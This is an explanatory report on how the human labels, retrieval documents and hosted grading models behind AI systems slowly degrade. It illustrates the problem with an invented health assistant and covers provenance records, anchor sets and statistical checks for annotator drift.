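# Gradual quality decay in the data, labels and third-party services behind AI systems

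## Which outside inputs AI safety work depends on, and how they decay

AI systems depend on many things that their developers neither make nor control. Annotators, who label, rate or compare examples for training and evaluation, often work for another company. Outside organisations write the documents that an assistant quotes, and another firm may run the model that grades its answers. An upstream input is anything that an AI system or its evaluation depends on and that people produce or maintain outside the model. Quality decay is a gradual, unintended decline in how accurate, consistent or up to date such an input is.

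Safety work is highly vulnerable to quality decay because judgements about harm come from people or other models, and few teams have an independent standard to check them against. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners what made it hard to monitor AI systems in use. Their answers included missing reference data and the difficulty of detecting drift (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

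### Where the inputs enter

Human judgement enters during training, when annotators compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs roughly as the annotators would. They then train the assistant to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the reward model a proxy for human preference and complain that research on training methods tends to assume the feedback is sound.

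That feedback carries less information than it may seem to. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and may still be incorrect. Some developers collect ratings on an eight-point scale and then reduce them to a win or loss before training. Most of the labelling goes through vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators and sell their labels. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, small for the trade, in which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the late ones. The buyer sees the batches but not the workforce, and has no guarantee that annotators judge "better" the same way in week six as in week one.

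A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a text is harmful or breaks a rule. It can block dangerous requests or withhold dangerous answers. Usually, annotators label individual texts as harmful or safe and developers train the classifier to reproduce those labels, so the labels determine what it treats as dangerous.

When someone asks a question, many assistants search a retrieval corpus, a stored collection of documents, before they answer. The software puts passages that seem relevant into the model's prompt, and the model composes its answer from them. An edit to one document can therefore change what the assistant tells people about a medicine, even if the model stays the same. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines this case by altering the corpus instead of the model's weights and auditing how the answers change.

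Evaluations also depend on a scoring tool, which is any classifier, model or service that assigns the scores. In large evaluations this is often another language model, which receives the question, the answer and a scoring guide, and returns a number. The grading model is commonly hosted, meaning that a provider runs it and customers reach it over the internet, so customers cannot inspect what they are getting. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, observes that teams assume such a grader stays the same, and so interpret a falling score as a sign that their product is getting worse.

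### An invented example

Later sections will return to this example, which is invented, as are all its figures. A health-information assistant answers questions about symptoms, medicines and vaccinations. Its developer buys 10,000 harm labels a month from a single vendor, each marking one answer as harmful or safe, and uses them to train the safety classifier that screens the assistant's answers. The assistant retrieves information from a corpus of 50,000 documents, including treatment guidelines and medicine leaflets. A hosted model from another company grades the answers, and the average grade is the metric the developer monitors.

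*Testing the Black Box* (2026), which concerns independent evaluation of consumer health assistants, lists model versions, system prompts, routing logic and safety classifiers among the parts that may change without notice. Clinical trials report the dose and the device version, but researchers who study these assistants often cannot give equivalent details.

### Three forms of decay

Sometimes the producer's standard changes. In annotator drift, the same annotator, or the same pool, comes to judge comparable items differently over time. Suppose that in January the vendor's annotators mark as harmful any answer that gives a dose without mentioning kidney disease. By September, after some staff turnover and many thousands of similar answers, they mark most of these as safe, though nobody decided on the change. The files still arrive on time with every field filled in, but the "safe" label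 now includes answers that would have been marked harmful in January.

An input can become wrong without changing, because the facts it describes change. Suppose a leaflet in the corpus gives a maximum daily dose, and the medicines regulator later lowers the maximum. The leaflet is now an outdated document, meaning that it was correct when the developer stored it but is wrong today. Answer keys, the stored answers that a test counts as correct, go out of date in the same way, so an assistant that gives the new dose loses a mark.

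Suppliers also sometimes replace the product. Providers change model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged web address, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), and customers may then get new refusals, lower accuracy or output that their software cannot read. Vendors also replace models openly, retiring them on published schedules, and customers must move to a successor or lose access, as Xu and Wu (2026) note in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*.

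Replacing a model used as a grader can change the results drastically. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the grader of a fixed set of proposals and kept everything else the same. Of the proposals that made the top 30%, 59% changed. The new version gave 93% of all proposals an identical score.

Replacement is hardly gradual, and the word "decay" fits it less well than it fits a lapsing standard or an ageing document. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested the effect of version updates on essay scoring. Its pre-registered hypothesis was that an update would shift how severely a grader marks while leaving a standard measure of agreement equivalent. The hypothesis failed, as agreement clearly moved in four of the five updates. The direction was not consistent, and one update of Anthropic's Sonnet model raised agreement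 while the next lowered it by more. Replacement still belongs with the other two forms because the customer may not be told about it, and because a system with several suppliers goes through many such jumps in a year, which together can look to the customer like a slow decline.

In all three cases, the user sees a wrong answer or a wrong score, but the repairs have little in common. Annotators whose standards have lapsed need new instructions, an old leaflet needs replacing, and a new grader needs to be measured against the old one. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies failures with this difference in mind. It counts obsolete regulatory information from a stale document index as an integration failure, and a shift in output after a provider's unannounced update as model drift.

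### Attacks, new questions and crashes

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants corrupted examples or documents to change how a system behaves. The damage may resemble decay, since a harmful item marked "safe" looks the same whether a tired annotator or a saboteur marked it. But an attacker chooses where to strike and can adapt to the defences. A random sample of labels will reveal a general decline in care in proportion to how common it is, but may easily miss forty planted items that all concern one drug. Rao and colleagues list the two problems separately, under functionality monitoring (does the system still work as intended?) and security monitoring (is it safe from attack and misuse?), though they grant that the categories overlap. A team that finds a cluster of bad labels may not know at first which problem it has. Checks for decay are not designed to withstand someone trying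 to defeat them, so a team with reason to suspect an attack needs security checks as well.

An assistant's answers can also get worse when users' questions change. A flu outbreak, for example, may bring a flood of questions that the corpus barely covers, even though every document in it is as good as before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) draws on an older distinction between data drift, in which the incoming cases change, and concept drift, in which the relation between a case and its correct answer changes. The flu questions are data drift, while the lowered maximum dose is concept drift because people ask the same question as last year and the right answer has changed.

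Crashes are easy to notice because an engineer gets a message when the vendor's delivery fails or the grader returns an error code. Partial failures are harder to notice than crashes but easier than gradual decay. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to engineering practice at Google, gives the example of a data field that was present in 90% of examples and suddenly appears in only 60%. The system keeps running on the remaining data.

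### Earlier work on the problem

Machine learning engineers described much of this before language models were in wide use. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham coined the term "technical debt" for the extra work that shortcuts in software cause later. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the idea to machine learning in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that dependencies on data create more of this work than dependencies on code, partly because engineers have standard tools for tracing which program uses which library, but far fewer for tracing the use of data.

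Sculley and colleagues point out that improving an input can do harm. Suppose a signal has always read too high, and the model that uses it has learned to compensate. If the signal's owner corrects it without telling anyone, the model goes on compensating for an error that no longer exists. The usual precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the input and adopt a new version only after testing it. Sculley and colleagues recommend this but list staleness as a drawback. A frozen copy protects the model from changes the supplier makes, but it becomes outdated as the world changes.

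Zinkevich reports that a data table in Google's app store, Play, went six months without an update. The system that used the table still behaved reasonably well, and no alarm sounded. Refreshing the table raised the app install rate by 2%.

The best-known field evidence is an interview study by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. In mid-2020 they interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, road safety and wildlife protection. They looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with data causes a chain of harmful effects. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. The slowest took two to three years to surface. Several would fit the forms of decay above.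 In one, weather moved traffic cameras out of position and the detection of violations failed. In another, a community health worker in India stopped entering data carefully because careful work had never led to higher pay.

These percentages are self-reports from people recruited partly through personal networks, many of whom had to collect their data from scratch, so they are weak evidence of how often a modern safety pipeline goes wrong. The more durable finding is that the teams had no direct measure of data quality and relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which reacts late to problems and does not identify their cause.

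### Why gradual decay goes unnoticed

Software reports an error when an input is missing or malformed, but not when a label is too lenient, a leaflet is out of date or a score comes from a different grader. Bajaj collected 36 public incidents that outsiders could verify and classed 53% of them as silent, meaning that people found them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The sample is small, one person assembled it, and it covers many kinds of AI failure besides decaying inputs. It also excludes failures that nobody has found, so the true silent share is probably higher.

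Averages over time hide recent drops in quality. Suppose the invented vendor mislabels 5% of items each month from January to June, and the rate then rises by one percentage point a month to 11% in December. The average for the year is 6.75%. A manager who compares that with the 5% in the original acceptance test sees only a modest decline, even though the December batch contains 1,100 wrong labels, up from 500 in June.

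Averaging over topics can also hide a decline. Li simulated a mild loss of quality confined to a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the loss, whether the stronger grader checked 10%, 20% or 30% of items, but one that tracked topics separately detected it at the same checking rates. Xu and Wu found a similar effect when they put 900 benchmark questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. The score on a test of instruction following rose by 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3% of the test's prompts, where its success rate fell by at least 20 points.

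Decay is hardest to detect when the check drifts along with the thing it checks. If the developer of the health assistant tests its safety classifier on fresh labels from the same vendor, and the classifier has learned the annotators' new leniency, it will agree with the equally lenient test labels. Measured accuracy stays flat as more harmful answers get through. If the grader judges each answer against the passages the assistant retrieved, an answer that repeats the old maximum dose matches its source and gets full marks. Graders can also share a bias with the systems they grade. *Testing the Black Box* warns that a model whose training favoured agreeable answers may rate agreeable answers highly, and in health advice these can include false reassurance.

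Bajaj distinguishes incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, from structural blindness, where no calculation on the available signals would expose the fault. The old leaflet is an incidental case, since a script could compare its date with the regulator's list of changes. The vendor's leniency is closer to structural, because a falling share of "harmful" marks may mean laxer annotators or a safer assistant, and the developer can seldom tell which from the labels alone. To tell them apart, the developer needs a judgement from outside the vendor on items that have not changed.

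## Recording where inputs come from and building a fixed reference set

A developer has to start keeping records before anything goes wrong. Without them, nobody can find out in September which instructions an annotator was following in January, or how that annotator would have judged a given answer then.

### The input inventory

The work starts with an inventory, a list with one line for each upstream input. Each line gives a person at the developer who answers for the input, the version now in use, and the safety decision that rests on it. For the invented health assistant, part of the list might look like this:

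| Upstream input | Owner | Version in use | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm labels for training, from the vendor | Head of data | Guidelines v3, September batch | Which answers the safety classifier withholds |
| Harm labels for testing, from the same vendor | Head of data | Guidelines v3, March batch | Whether the classifier is accurate enough to use |
| Retrieval corpus | Clinical editor | Copy of 1 September | What the assistant tells people about doses |
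| Grading model, from another company | Evaluation lead | Provider's dated model name, grading prompt v7 | Whether a new release goes out |

Writing down the decisions lets the developer see where a decline would do the most harm and check that input first. It also reveals shared suppliers, such as the vendor whose leniency would affect both the training and test labels.

The version entry has to be exact enough for someone to obtain the same version again, so "latest" is not enough. For a model that labels or grades, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings, and how people validated the results.

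### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where a single label or document came from. A label's record should include at least a code for the annotator, the time, the version of the guidelines and the annotation tool. A document's record should include at least the source, the date the software fetched it and the date someone last confirmed that it was still current.

Suppose the vendor introduces new guidelines in July that count fewer answers as harmful, and moves its annotators over gradually. Of July's 10,000 labels, 6,000 follow the old version, and 20% of these are harmful. The other 4,000 follow the new version, and 10% are harmful. That makes 1,600 harmful labels in total, or 16%, down from 20% in June. If each label records its guideline version, the developer can split the total and see that annotators on the old guidelines judge as before, provided both groups saw similar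 answers. If it disagrees with the new rule, it can relabel only the 4,000. Without the version field, the developer can't tell the guideline change from annotator drift, and has to relabel all 10,000 or none.

Recording who submitted each label and when can reveal problems that an overall agreement score misses. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, using software that logged this information. Overall agreement was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which by convention counts as excellent. But agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 across the batches. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three people labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The logs also showed two annotators giving longer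 and longer runs of the same label.

The researchers treat the time gap as the main predictor of disagreement. This is open to doubt because the late batches were also the most spread out, so waning effort could explain both the gaps and the disagreement. Three people who label a tweet in the same minute may also be sitting together, which could make them agree more. Without the logs, we would have only the reassuring 0.76 and could not examine these explanations.

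Annotator codes matter especially for harm labels. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) removed the annotators with the least consistent ratings from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A buyer who receives only the final labels cannot run this test, which also requires some repeated items. A later section on annotators' standards covers repeated items.

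With documents, the date of last confirmation is the easiest field to neglect. A script may download all 50,000 documents every night, so every fetch date is yesterday's. But if a publisher puts the new edition of a leaflet at a new address and leaves the old file in place, the script will keep fetching the old edition, and its record will look up to date.

### Choosing, labelling and hiding anchor items

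The developer needs an anchor set to check whether inputs are correct, because records only show how the inputs were produced. An anchor set is a fixed set of items with carefully established labels, and annotators judge the same items repeatedly.

Advice on choosing the items conflicts. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that check items should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary work. In their experiments on a paid-survey platform, such items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular response. But these items were meant to detect whether people were trying. Annotators whose standard has slipped may be trying hard, and will still get the certain cases right. Their drift will show in borderline items, such as an answer that gives a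 correct dose but leaves out the warning about kidney disease.

An anchor set for safety labels needs ordinary cases, borderline cases and rare severe harms, and the developer has to pick the severe ones deliberately. If one answer in 500 is severely harmful, a random draw of 200 will probably contain none. Exam boards in England monitor markers with a similar set of "seeds", student responses that senior examiners have already marked. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for the exams regulator Ofqual, likewise advises choosing seeds from the whole range of marks, including zero and full marks.

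The people who set the anchor labels should not work for the vendor. A sound procedure is for two clinicians to label each item separately and discuss their differences, with a third deciding where they cannot agree. Kunilovskaya and colleagues built a reference set in roughly this way to check software that extracts details from research papers. It covered 72 annotation tasks, with 26 questions about each, and cost about €6,300 in staff time. They started with 61 papers and kept 41, dropping papers where they could not agree on the number of tasks or where too many tasks were difficult. That was reasonable for their purpose, but dropping disputed items from an anchor set leaves too few borderline cases, so it is better to keep them and record the disagreement.

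Careful labelling can matter more than the number of items. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from the dataset, which covers relations between people and organisations, and estimated that 6.7% of labels were wrong. Other researchers later checked all the items and found that 23.9% were wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites this as a warning against small samples. But a random sample of 300 at the 6.7% rate has a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points, so chance can hardly explain a gap of 17 points. The two teams probably counted different things as errors, in which case a larger sample would not have helped.

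The anchor items then have to be hidden among the real work. Exam boards mix seeds at random into the real marking and may stop and retrain an examiner whose mark for a seed is very different from the agreed one, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Rhead and colleagues put the typical rate at about 5% of responses. The crowdworkers who labelled images for *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) had a 10% chance of getting a check item with each task. At 5%, the invented developer would mix 500 anchor items into each month's 10,000, in the same format as the rest, and would pay for 500 labels it does not need. It should also record how it chose the items, how often they appear and what score counts as a pass, all of which are on the reporting checklist in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021).

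### How large the set must be

If annotators label a share *p* of *n* anchor items correctly, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 92% accuracy this gives:

| Anchor items | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8 points | ±7.5 points |
| 200 | 1.9 points | ±3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.7 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. With 50 items, a true score of 92% is hard to tell from 86%. To estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong, Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items. They calculate that 456 are enough for a margin of plus or minus two percentage points when the true error rate is 5%.

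Reusing the same items makes comparisons over time more precise. Suppose annotators label 184 of 200 items correctly in January (92%) and 176 in September (88%). With a fresh random sample each time, the 4-point drop would have a standard error of 3.0 points and could easily be chance. With the same 200 items, only those whose result changed add to the uncertainty. If 12 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the standard error is 2.0 points, half the size of the drop.

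The size of the smallest group that needs its own estimate matters more than the total size of the reference set. If the set includes 40 severe harms and annotators catch all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. With 300 severe harms and no misses, it could be as high as about 1%. Scores for individual annotators are even less precise. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that each worker should get as many check items as the square root of the number of labels they provide. An annotator who provides 500 labels a month would get 22 check items, and at 92% accuracy the standard error would be 5.8 points. That is precise enough to identify an annotator who is guessing, but not one who has become slightly lenient.

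### How anchor sets fail

Annotators may learn to recognise the items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that workers flag check questions that come from a small, repeated pool. Rhead and colleagues add that examiners who receive feedback on a seed, including its correct mark, may remember it when the seed comes back. Blocking people for a wrong answer, as the *Un-Doubling Diffusion* team did, also reveals that the item is a check. A developer that wants to discipline annotators should use separate items and give no feedback on the anchor set. It can test for recognition by adding new items of the same kind. If annotators do much better on the old items, they have probably learned them.

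Anchor labels can go out of date, just as benchmark answer keys do. If a drug's maximum dose changes, for example, annotators who know the new dose will be marked wrong for a correct answer. Each anchor label therefore needs a record of when it was last confirmed.

An overall average can hide a decline here too. Suppose that in the example above, 160 of the 200 items are clear-cut and 40 are borderline. Annotators get all 160 clear-cut items right in both months, but the number of borderline items they get right falls from 24 to 16. The overall score drops by 4 points, while accuracy on borderline items drops by 20, from 60% to 40%. Perfect scores can also be uninformative, since a seed on which every examiner agrees may be a blank page, as Rhead and colleagues point out. The developer should report each group of items separately.

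The most damaging failure is quietly revising the reference labels. Someone reviews the items that annotators missed in September, decides that eight of the reference labels were too strict, and changes them to match the annotators' answers. The score returns to 184 out of 200, which hides the drop. Deleting the items that people often get wrong has the same effect, and Rhead and colleagues warn that it would be very easy to do.

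Some revisions are justified, though. When most examiners give a seed the same mark and it differs from the official one, the official mark may be wrong. But the boards kept no formal record of who had set each mark, so Rhead and colleagues had to assume that all the marks were right. A developer can correct labels safely if it saves the revised set as a new version instead of overwriting the old one, recording who made each change and why. In the example, it can then use the annotators' stored answers to recalculate January's score under the new labels, which keeps the comparison fair.

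### Frozen sets and overlapping renewal

A frozen set gives the cleanest comparison over time, but its items are the most likely to become outdated or be recognised. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American school pupils, has faced this trade-off for decades. Its reading scores appeared to drop steeply between 1984 and 1986, partly because the test itself had changed, including the order of the questions (Zwick, 1992). Education Week (1990) reported that the official analysis concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. For an anchor set, this means freezing the labelling screen and the surrounding work as far as possible, along with the items.

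By 2004 some of the material in the long-running tests of the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) was out of date. The organisers assigned pupils at random to the original test or a revised one. According to the *2004 Bridge Study* from NCES, the US education statistics agency, the only source of difference was that the revised test admitted pupils who needed special arrangements, and the trend line could therefore continue.

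An anchor set can be renewed in the same way, a part at a time. Suppose the developer replaces 50 of its 200 items each quarter and uses the outgoing and incoming items side by side for a month. Annotators get 92% of the outgoing items right and 86% of the incoming ones. The same people judged both in the same month, so the new items are probably harder, and the developer can allow for that in later scores. But with 50 items in each group, the measured gap has a standard error of up to 6.2 points. Because each renewal changes a quarter of the set, it adds an error of up to 1.6 points to the overall score, and after four renewals the accumulated error can reach 3.1 points. An overlap of two months instead of one would cut these errors by about 30%.

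Over a year or more, errors in linking successive versions of a renewed reference set can hide a slow decline in quality. The best arrangement is probably to combine a frozen core with a larger set that is renewed regularly. The core would contain items whose answers are unlikely to become outdated, and annotators would see it only once or twice a year. The larger set would be for monthly use, and the developer would replace only some of its items at a time so that consecutive versions overlap.

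### What published datasets report

Few published datasets come with this kind of evidence. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about half of which involved human annotation or checking. Among the papers with manual annotation, 52% reported agreement between annotators, 18% an error rate and only 9% the use of control questions. In 46% of the labelling projects, readers could not tell how the team had combined several people's labels into one. The median sample for estimating an error rate was 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

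Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model matched their reference labels about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two people matched each other. For 90.4% of tasks, the papers reported how annotators were recruited, but they released the guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned annotator training for 18.7%. Reporting improved until about 2022 and more slowly after that.

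Both audits count what papers mention, and teams may well keep records they never publish. The audits also cover research datasets, so they are weak evidence about what commercial vendors store. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting was least complete in papers where people had judged model output. Those papers left out recruitment, training and quality control more often than papers that built datasets for others to use.

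## Checking whether annotators' standards are changing

A lower score on the anchor set shows that annotators now judge differently, but not why. The fix depends on the cause, so tired annotators need shorter sessions, for example, while annotators who have reinterpreted an unclear rule need a clearer one.

### Why standards change

Fatigue can change people's judgement within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The later readings therefore produced more false alarms, so fatigue does not necessarily make annotators more lenient.

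Habit changes annotators' standards more slowly. Someone who has just marked thirty answers safe may read the next one less closely. Annotators also decide for themselves what unclear rules mean. If the invented vendor's guidelines ask for "relevant cautions" with every dose, annotators may decide over the summer that a link to the leaflet is enough.

Annotators can become stricter with practice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged whether uses of "rather than" in scientific papers were annoying. One reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase while labelling, and objected to about 12% of the uses from 2026 papers in the main task and 18% in a later one.

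The pool's labeling rate can also change even if no individual annotator's standards do. Suppose ten annotators each mark 20% of answers as harmful in January, and by September the vendor has replaced five of them with people who mark 12%. The pool's rate falls to 16%. If the developer has annotator codes, it can see that the five who stayed still mark 20% and that only the newcomers need training. Annotators who start using chatbots can also shift the results, which the next section covers.

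People may also widen a category when clear cases of it become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants who were asked to pick out blue dots began to call some purple dots blue as blue dots became scarce. The same thing happened when participants judged whether research proposals were unethical, a task closer to harm labelling. In later experiments with dots, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the effect reversed when people learned after each answer whether they were right, making them more reluctant to use the rare category.

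If this holds for harm labels, it could hide an improvement. As the health assistant gives fewer dangerous answers, annotators who get no feedback may start marking small omissions as harmful, which would keep the measured harm rate flat. One precaution is to keep the mix of clear and borderline cases roughly constant. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 papers in their second batch partly for this reason.

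### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

Three measures help to tell these causes apart. Inter-annotator agreement compares different people's labels for the same item. Self-consistency compares one person's label with the label they gave the same item earlier. The third measure is accuracy on anchors. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| What is happening | Agreement | Self-consistency over months | Accuracy on anchors |
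|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes lenient together | Steady | Falls, mostly from harmful to safe | Falls on borderline harms |
| Some annotators tire and guess | Falls | Falls, in both directions | Falls |
| New recruits apply another standard | Falls | Steady | Low for the recruits |
| One person has a different view of harm | Low but steady | Steady | Low but steady for that person |

Measuring agreement between annotators doesn't detect the first case in the table, which is the most dangerous one for a safety classifier. Measuring agreement also requires at least two people to label the same item. The hypothetical developer buys one label per answer, so it would have to pay for second labels on a sample.

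Raw agreement overstates reliability because people who choose labels at random will sometimes match. Randolph's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the share of label pairs that match and *k* is the number of available labels. With five labels, random choices match 20% of the time. A kappa of 0.92 therefore means raw agreement of 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.2, or about 94%, and a kappa of 0.60 means 68%.

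Kappa depends on how many labels count as available. In the Setswana study described in the previous section, annotators could mark a tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, but mixed and indeterminate rarely appeared in the results. With all five labels counted, the overall kappa of 0.76 corresponds to raw agreement of about 81%. With *k* = 3, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.71, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.75 for excellent agreement.

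Measures of agreement estimate chance agreement differently and can give very different results when one label is rare, as "harmful" often is. Zamaraeva and colleagues' two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 on whether a use was annoying. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare categories, was 0.86 for the same labels. A developer tracking agreement over time should choose one measure in advance and keep to it.

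### What a falling kappa can mean

The Setswana study, in which kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60, is a good test of how well agreement data can identify the cause of a decline. The three annotators were students who practised on 65 tweets and then worked through seven batches of about 500. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

Harder tweets do not seem to be the reason. Abdulmumin and colleagues found almost the same agreement on short and long tweets, and on tweets that software identified as Setswana and those it identified as another language. About seven in ten disagreements were between the negative and neutral labels, which are often hard to tell apart when political comment is indirect or ironic.

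Haste does not explain the fall in kappa either. The annotators sped up from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first and second batches, when kappa held steady, and they worked about as fast on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. A rule against working too fast would probably not have prevented the decline.

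As the previous section noted, agreement was lower when more time passed between the first and last person's label. The full breakdown is:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to scheduling. The first three batches fell in ordinary teaching weeks, the fifth coincided with end-of-term deadlines, and the seventh took a month, with an average gap of more than 20 days. They suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases in similar ways. They recommend that all annotators finish a batch within about 48 hours or, where possible, label the same tweets together in live online sessions.

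But the counts in the table are also consistent with the earlier suggestion that the annotators sat together. For 901 tweets, all three labels fell within a minute. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, this required the annotators to stay within about three to seven tweets of each other. If they had worked at their own pace on the same afternoon, far more than 120 tweets should have fallen in the 1-to-60-minute range. The study describes the work as independent, and the annotators had no access to each other's labels, but they could still have talked if they were in the same room. Raw agreement of 98% is also surprisingly high for a task with such an unclear boundary.

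If the annotators did confer, the early kappa was too high and the later figures are closer to what independent annotators achieve. The last batch's 0.60 is not far below the 0.65 for all tweets with gaps of more than a day, so a change in working habits could account for most of the fall. In that case, live joint sessions would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. Readers can test this explanation with the published timestamps by calculating kappa for each batch using only tweets with gaps of more than a day. If kappa still falls steeply, waning effort becomes the more likely explanation.

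The direct evidence of waning effort is that runs of the same label grew from an average of 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Attentive annotators would also produce runs of roughly that length, which weakens this evidence. If labels come in random order and *p* is the share of each label, the average run is 1/(1 − Σ*p*²), or about 1.6 tweets for the dataset's overall mix of labels. A batch with more negative tweets would have longer runs.

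Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. That threshold would not work for harm labels, because if 20% of answers are harmful, the expected average is already 3.1. A developer should instead compare the actual runs with the runs in a shuffled copy of the same labels, and should send items to annotators in random order.

### Hidden repeats

A developer can measure an annotator's self-consistency by giving them an item they have already labelled, under a new identifier. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in a different session. They estimate that repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator enough for a reliable estimate. However, at 80% consistency, 20 repeats give a standard error of 9 percentage points, so this few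 repeats have the same limits as a small number of anchors.

Having annotators label the same item twice in one day mostly measures carelessness. To find out whether standards have changed since January, the developer has to include January's items in September's work.

It should then look at the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose the invented vendor's annotators in September relabel 200 answers they first labeled in January, and change 26 of the labels, which makes their self-consistency 87%. If 13 go from harmful to safe and 13 from safe to harmful, the annotators are inconsistent but no more lenient than before. If 20 go from harmful to safe and only 6 the other way, they have probably become more lenient.

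McNemar's test ignores the items that kept their label and calculates the probability that the changed ones would split at least as unevenly as they did if both directions were equally likely. For a split of 20 to 6, that probability is about 0.9%. Passing the usual 5% threshold takes at least six changes, and if there are only six, all must be in the same direction.

The developer must choose which items to have labeled again without looking at their first labels. If it chooses only answers that annotators marked harmful in January, every change will be from harmful to safe, and ordinary inconsistency will look like growing leniency.

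Zamaraeva and colleagues had each of their two annotators label 80 items twice, and the labels matched on 61 and 67 items. One annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. The test found no one-way change for either annotator (*p* = 1 and *p* = 0.5), but the second annotator made too few changes for the test to detect one.

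Each repeat also came from the same batch as the original, so the repeats could not show a shift between batches. The second annotator objected to 5.6% of the 2026 uses in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Within each batch, the rate was flat.

### Accuracy over a session

A developer that knows the correct answers can track each annotator's accuracy through a session. Mou and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small photos into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was about 95%, but 18 workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on their second hundred photos than on their first. If every worker had been steadily 95% accurate, chance would have produced only one or two such drops. Chance drops are more common among less accurate workers, but most of the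 18 are probably real. Nine of the 18 workers had passed the attention checks.

The individual curves differ widely. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 photos and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% correct around photos 100 to 120 and then recovered fully, while passing nine of ten attention checks. A third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, and then declined before partly recovering. A single accuracy figure for the session would hide these differences and lead a buyer to reject all of someone's work when only twenty labels were bad.

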